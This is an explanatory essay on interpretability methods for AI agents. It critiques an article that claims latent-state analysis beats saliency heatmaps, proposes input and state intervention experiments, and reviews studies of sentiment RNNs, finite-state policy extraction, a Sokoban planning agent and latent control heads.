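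Here $d$ is the distance between the contexts, $S$ is salience and $\theta$ is a threshold. The agent leaps when doing so would raise salience enough. The main text doesn't define the distance, or what it means to differentiate salience with respect to an operator, so the leap can't be programmed from this formula alone.

Finally, the internal narrative generator summarises each state and links it to earlier ones, producing a running account of the agent's reasoning. This account could easily be plausible but unfaithful. Mahrouk lists this problem in a table of open challenges as "Story ≠ verification" for narrative systems.

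### The evidence in the article

The claim about heatmaps rests on one figure. Its left half is a grid of coloured words, including "generic", "move" and "adversary", which Mahrouk labels "Local Saliency". The right half shows three curves over time, labelled "Move", "Seek" and "Token". According to the caption, this is a case study in which the heatmap misidentifies the relevant tokens and the curves reveal the true sources of control. But the main text gives no model, input or measurement for it. Without an intervention, we can't know which tokens were relevant, so the figure is best read as an illustration of the idea.

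A table of failing methods gives six methods a "coherence score", from 0.35 for gradient times input to 0.51 for integrated gradients, with attention rollout at 0.47. Mahrouk says the scores come from "narrative divergence benchmarks" but doesn't describe the benchmarks or explain how to compute coherence. The table has no score for the proposed method, so it can't show that following latent states works better.

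The article reports three experiments that disturbed the proposed architecture. Raising the salience of one context made leaps 42 percent more frequent, adding noise to an intention made them 23 percent more frequent, and deleting a context made them 5 percent less frequent. Since the architecture leaps when salience passes a threshold, the first result is roughly what we would expect from its design. None of the experiments compares the latent states with a token map.

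Another table lists cases in which the same disturbance led to different outputs depending on the "cognitive state". Several rows compare models with different training, such as one with and one without fine-tuning on factual questions, so different outputs are expected. Even if a single model's response depended on its state, a map of one run could still be accurate for that run.

Mahrouk calls the work "an exploratory step" and lists reproducibility and the lack of human validation among its limitations. He refers readers to a supplement for pseudo-code and random seeds, and says the code and logs will go into a public archive. The proposed validation includes tests on recordings of brain activity, which wouldn't settle whether heatmaps pick the wrong tokens. The references also need checking before anyone relies on them, because one entry describes the same 2023 report as both DeepMind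 research and an OpenAI technical report.

### A procedure that could test the idea

Mahrouk claims that the heatmap's top token doesn't drive the action, and that analysing the latent states reveals something that does. An experimenter can test both claims on the same runs.

1. **Record the runs.** Give the agent several hundred tasks that can end in either of two actions. At every step, save the input, each module's internal vector $h_t$, the module that acted, and anything the agent wrote to its memory.
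2. **Find a direction that predicts the action.** On half of the tasks, fit a linear classifier that predicts the eventual action from $h_t$. Its output is the latent score $s_t = w \cdot h_t + b$. Use the same $w$ and $b$ at every step, because otherwise a jump may come from the change of classifier.
3. **Plot the score over time.** On the remaining tasks, compute $s_t - s_{t-1}$ at each step and mark the large changes.
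4. **List what entered.** For each jump, write down the user's text, tool results, memory notes and changes of module at that step.
5. **Change the input.** Replace each listed item with a neutral one and let the agent continue from there. Do the same with the token that the heatmap ranks highest.
6. **Change the state.** Leave the input alone and set the latent score to the value $s^*$ that it had in a run without the item:

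$$h_t' = h_t + \frac{s^* - s_t}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

As a control, move $h_t$ equally far in several random directions.

The fifth step provides the comparison the article lacks. If replacing the item at the largest jump changes the action in 60 of 100 runs, and replacing the heatmap's top token changes it in 20, the latent states identified what drives that agent's actions better than the heatmap did.

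The classifier also needs a baseline. If a similar classifier predicts the action equally well from the raw input, the latent score may only indicate the kind of task. For example, if an agent usually hands angry customers to a person, the score may only measure the customer's anger.

In agents built on language models, the model usually has no vector that persists from one step to the next. It computes its vectors from each step's prompt, so a natural choice for $h_t$ is the vector at the prompt's last position. If a score stays high for ten steps, something in each of those prompts is keeping it high, perhaps the original instruction or a note that the agent wrote about it.

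Restarting the agent at different steps can show when it makes a decision, without using a classifier. Suppose half of the runs restarted before step 1 end in a given action, compared with 95 percent of those restarted after it. If the latent score only jumps at step 3, the classifier detects the decision two steps late. This check needs some variation in the later steps, because a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment ends the same way from every restart.

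### Five steps, worked by hand

Suppose a customer-service agent has one module that answers questions and another that hands the case to a person. At step 5, it hands the case over if its latent score is above 1. These are invented numbers for one run:

| Step | What entered | Change in score | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction to hand this customer to a person | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | The customer's name | 0.1 | 2.1 |
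| 3 | An order number | -0.1 | 2.0 |
| 4 | An empty search result | 0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | The word "refund" | 0.1 | 2.1 |

The agent hands the case over. At step 5, "refund" receives 85 percent of the attention, so a heatmap makes it look like the reason for the handover. This is plausible, since many companies want a person to handle refunds.

Neutralising step 1 leaves a score of 0.1, and the agent answers the customer itself. Neutralising step 5 leaves a score of 2.0, and the agent still hands the case over. So the instruction, not "refund", drove the action. The 85 percent attention weight on "refund" may still be accurate, because the model may have used the word to write a summary for its human colleague.

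Investigating only the largest jump can miss other tokens that the action depends on. If the instruction had added only 0.95, the final score would have been 1.05. Neutralising the instruction would then leave 0.1, and neutralising "refund", whose jump was smaller, would leave 0.95, so either change would reverse the action.

Reading these results off the table also assumes that each contribution stays the same when another is removed. If the instruction had been to hand over refund cases, removing it would probably have changed the effect of "refund" as well. Subtracting the instruction's contribution from the curve would miss that change, so the experimenter has to rerun the agent.

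### Sentiment networks that keep a running score

Some trained networks work much like this example. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues studied four kinds of recurrent network on three sets of reviews in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019). A recurrent network suits this analysis because it updates a single vector after every word.

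The researchers looked for fixed points, which are vectors that the network leaves almost unchanged when it receives no input. If $F$ is the network's update rule, a fixed point $h^*$ satisfies

$$h^* \approx F(h^*, 0)$$

They found about 500 approximate fixed points for each architecture, lying along a nearly one-dimensional curve called a line attractor. The curve's direction matched the weights the network uses to compute its answer. The network's vector can stay at any point on the curve, so its position stores a running score. Words such as "amazing" moved the vector towards the positive end, words such as "horrible" moved it towards the negative end, and neutral words barely moved it.

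Near a fixed point, the network behaves approximately linearly, and at each step it multiplies the effect of an earlier word along a given direction by a number $\lambda$. After $k$ steps, $\lambda^k$ of the effect remains. The time constant, measured in tokens, is

$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|$$

In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two had time constants of about 100. By the end of an average review, which was about 175 words long, the first word would keep about 84 percent of its effect along the slowest direction and about 17 percent along the next two. In the customer-service example, the score did not decay, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the instruction's contribution of 2.0 would fade to 0.82 by step 5, so the total would be 0.91 and the agent would not hand the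 case over.

This evidence is stronger than a classifier's accuracy because it comes from the network's own update rule. The linear approximation had an error of about 10 percent for a single step, but errors built up over many steps, and the linearised network classified reviews much worse than the original. A further test would be to move the vector along the line partway through a review and see whether the label changes.

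The finding supports following states over time, but not Mahrouk's verdict on token maps. Each word's push along the line is a score for that word, and colouring the words by these scores would produce a saliency map. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that in nearly all cases the networks mainly count positive and negative words. A simple classifier that ignores word order did about as well, with 88.5 percent accuracy on IMDb reviews against 86.9 for the LSTM, and 93.4 against 95.1 on Yelp. The saliency map should therefore be fairly good for these networks, but few agents have tasks that reduce to counting words.

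Order does matter for a word like "not". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examines a network trained on a toy task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" affects the next four. The network again had a line attractor, along with directions in which the effects of these two words decayed more quickly. In "not good", the score may therefore jump at "good" even though "not" determined the direction of the jump. A list of inputs should include those just before each jump as well as those at the jump.

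An agent with more than two modules also needs more than one score. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) reports that earlier research on tasks with $N$ classes found attractors that form a simplex with $N-1$ dimensions, which is a line for two classes and a triangle for three. An agent that chooses among three modules would therefore probably need at least two latent scores, and a plot of only one may not show a jump.

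### Policies turned into finite-state machines

When a network's latent states fall into separate groups, a list of states and the transitions between them is easier to follow than a curve. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) shows how to extract such a list from a trained game-playing network. The researchers train small networks that compress each internal vector and each observation into a short code whose entries are -1, 0 or 1. They insert these small networks into the original network and record which code follows which. The result is a finite-state machine in which each state has an action and the next observation determines the next state. The converted network often performed nearly the same as the original.

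In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) used such machines to find out when observations matter. They looked for decision points, which are states where the next state depends on what the agent observes. They then removed the branches at each decision point one at a time, starting with the least used, and forced the agent down the most common branch instead. If the agent's score held up, they left the branch out.

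They tried this on seven deterministic Atari games and three control tasks. They built two machines for each, and the table gives some results for the one with the longer observation codes.

| Task | States | Decision points before | Decision points after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Bowling | 630 | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 895 | 34 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,080 |
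| Space Invaders | 1,914 | 35 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| Balancing a pole | 8 | 7 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 1,389 | 249 | 230 | 204.9 | 197.3 |

In all seven Atari games, the agent scored just as well when it ignored the screen and followed a fixed sequence of actions. Some decision points remained in the two control tasks shown, which have random elements, and nearly all remained in the landing task.

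In Pong, the agent entered one of several loops at the start of each round. The observations behind these loops were nearly identical, but the ball started in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the agent had learned a separate loop for each. It lost no points when restricted to a single loop. A saliency map based on integrated gradients highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which suggests instead that the agent was aiming.

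Danesh and colleagues conclude that people's intuitions about highlighted inputs can be highly misleading. But their result doesn't show that the map was unfaithful. The ball's position did determine which loop the agent entered, so the map may well have been right by the definition of driving a decision. The mistake would be to infer that the agent needed the ball's position to play well. Pruning tests only whether an input improves the outcome, not whether it changes the action.

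When Danesh and colleagues made the Atari games random, different episodes passed through largely separate sets of states, and the machines became hard to analyse. A language-model agent on live websites would probably have the same problem, since it rarely sees the same page twice.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) is the best example to follow for the whole procedure. It examines whether an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid, plans ahead even though nobody built a planning component into it. The agent is a three-layer recurrent network that updates its internal state three times before each move.

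First, the researchers trained linear classifiers to predict the agent's future actions from its internal state. For every square of the grid, one classifier predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. Both did far better than classifiers that received only the picture of the board, so the internal state contained information that simple classifiers couldn't extract from the board alone.

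The researchers then followed the predictions over time. The predicted moves formed routes from boxes to targets, which grew and changed during the first few steps. In some puzzles, the agent seemed to start with a direct route that was blocked and then replace it with a longer one. When the researchers forced the agent to wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra internal updates, the classifiers predicted its later behaviour more accurately. This fits a plan that improves over time, but the plan could still have been a by-product that the agent didn't use.

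To rule that out, the researchers changed the agent's plan. They designed puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the classifier's vector for "never" to the internal state at squares on the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar length. The table gives success rates in percent over 200 puzzles of each type.

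| Layer | Agent's route, classifier's vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, classifier's vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The classifier's vectors worked much better than random ones in every layer, which is good evidence that the plan affects what the agent does. The comparison with random vectors is essential, because in most cases they also sent the agent the long way about 30 percent of the time. Their success varied widely between sets, with standard deviations above 30 points for the agent's route, so a study with a single random vector might have found almost no effect or a very large one.

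Bush and colleagues had advantages that someone studying a language-model agent usually lacks. The agent's internal state has a position for each square of the board, so they knew where to look, and they could guess in advance that plans would consist of moves and pushes. They also repeated part of the intervention at every step, which is stronger than a single change at the moment of a jump. Their experiments show what the internal plan does, but not which features of the board produced it. Finding those features would require moving a wall or a box and watching how the plan changes.

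### Reading decisions from a language model's hidden states

For language models, the closest recent work is a system that uses internal vectors to decide what an agent should do next. *Multi-Head Latent Control* (Ghasemabadi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attaches two small networks to a language model without changing the model itself. The networks are called heads, but they are not attention heads. Both read the sequence of internal vectors at the tokens the model has generated. The Capability Head estimates whether the model can handle the task, and if the score is below 0.8, the task is passed to a larger model. Otherwise, the Resolution Head determines whether the model asks for more information, uses a tool, declines or answers directly.

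On AndroidWorld, a set of tasks in phone apps, a 4-billion-parameter model completed 47 percent of the tasks and a 32-billion-parameter model completed 58 percent. Choosing between the two at each step raised success to 60 percent and cut calls to the larger model from 3,595 to 300. On a benchmark of decisions about when to use tools, the Resolution Head raised a 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52.7 to 65.1 percent.

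The internal vectors therefore contain useful information about what the agent should do. The experiments in the main text don't show that this information controls what the underlying model does, because they read the vectors without changing them. Some results suggest that it doesn't. In a test on trivia questions, the 4-billion-parameter model searched the web only 67 times and missed 708 searches that it needed. When the Capability Head made the decision, the model searched 518 times and the missed searches fell to 244. So in many cases the vectors indicated that the model needed to search, but it didn't.

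That is a clear case of information being present without controlling the action. The vectors might encode the topic of a question rather than a judgement that help is needed, and the Capability Head might have learned from its training examples that the model does badly on that topic.

In the combined system, however, the head's score controls which model acts, by design. A score above 0.8 keeps the task with the small model, and a score below 0.8 hands it over. A developer can replace tokens in the prompt, let the small model respond again, and see which replacements move the score across 0.8. This would explain why the system switched models, but not why the small model would have failed.

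### A score that tracks the action without causing it

A latent score can predict an action perfectly and have no effect on it. Suppose the customer-service agent chooses the handover in one module and copies the choice to a second module, which writes the message "I'm transferring you now". A classifier trained on the second module's vectors would produce a score that jumps at step 1 and predicts every handover. Overwriting that score would change the message, but the customer would still be transferred to a person.

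Replacing the instruction wouldn't reveal this, because it would change both the copy and the action. It would correctly show that the instruction drove the handover, but not which internal vector carried its influence. That is why the procedure has one intervention on the input and another on the state. Together they have four possible results:

| Replacing the item changes the action | Overwriting the score changes the action | Likely explanation |
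|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The item drives the action, and the score probably carries its influence |
| Yes | No | The item drives the action by another route, or other vectors hold copies of the score |
| No | Yes | The score can control the action, but it doesn't depend on this item alone |
| No | No | The score only tracks the action, or both the item and the score have backups |

The third result can be useful even though it doesn't identify a token. In the study of web agents that named elements missing from the page, moving an internal vector along a classifier's direction prevented most of the errors, but the researchers couldn't tell which prompt entries had caused them.

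As in activation patching, overwriting the score can produce a positive result through disruption alone, so the procedure takes the new value from a real run and adds random directions as a control. A negative result is also uncertain, because later components can compensate for the change.

Timing doesn't establish a cause either. The score may jump when the agent writes down a choice it has already made. For example, a classifier may respond strongly when the agent writes "This customer needs a person" at step 3, although the instruction at step 1 had already determined the choice. Deleting the sentence and letting the agent continue would test this. If the agent writes much the same sentence again and hands the case over, the decision didn't depend on the sentence.

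A jump in the latent score is therefore a candidate for testing, just as a dark token on a heatmap is. Jumps can shorten the search. A run of 50 steps with 2,000 new tokens each contains 100,000 tokens, far too many to replace one at a time. If the score changes sharply at only three steps, the experimenter can first replace everything that entered at each of those steps, then test smaller parts of any step where this changes the action. Replacing the contents of a few steps where the score stays steady can also catch items that change the action without moving the score.
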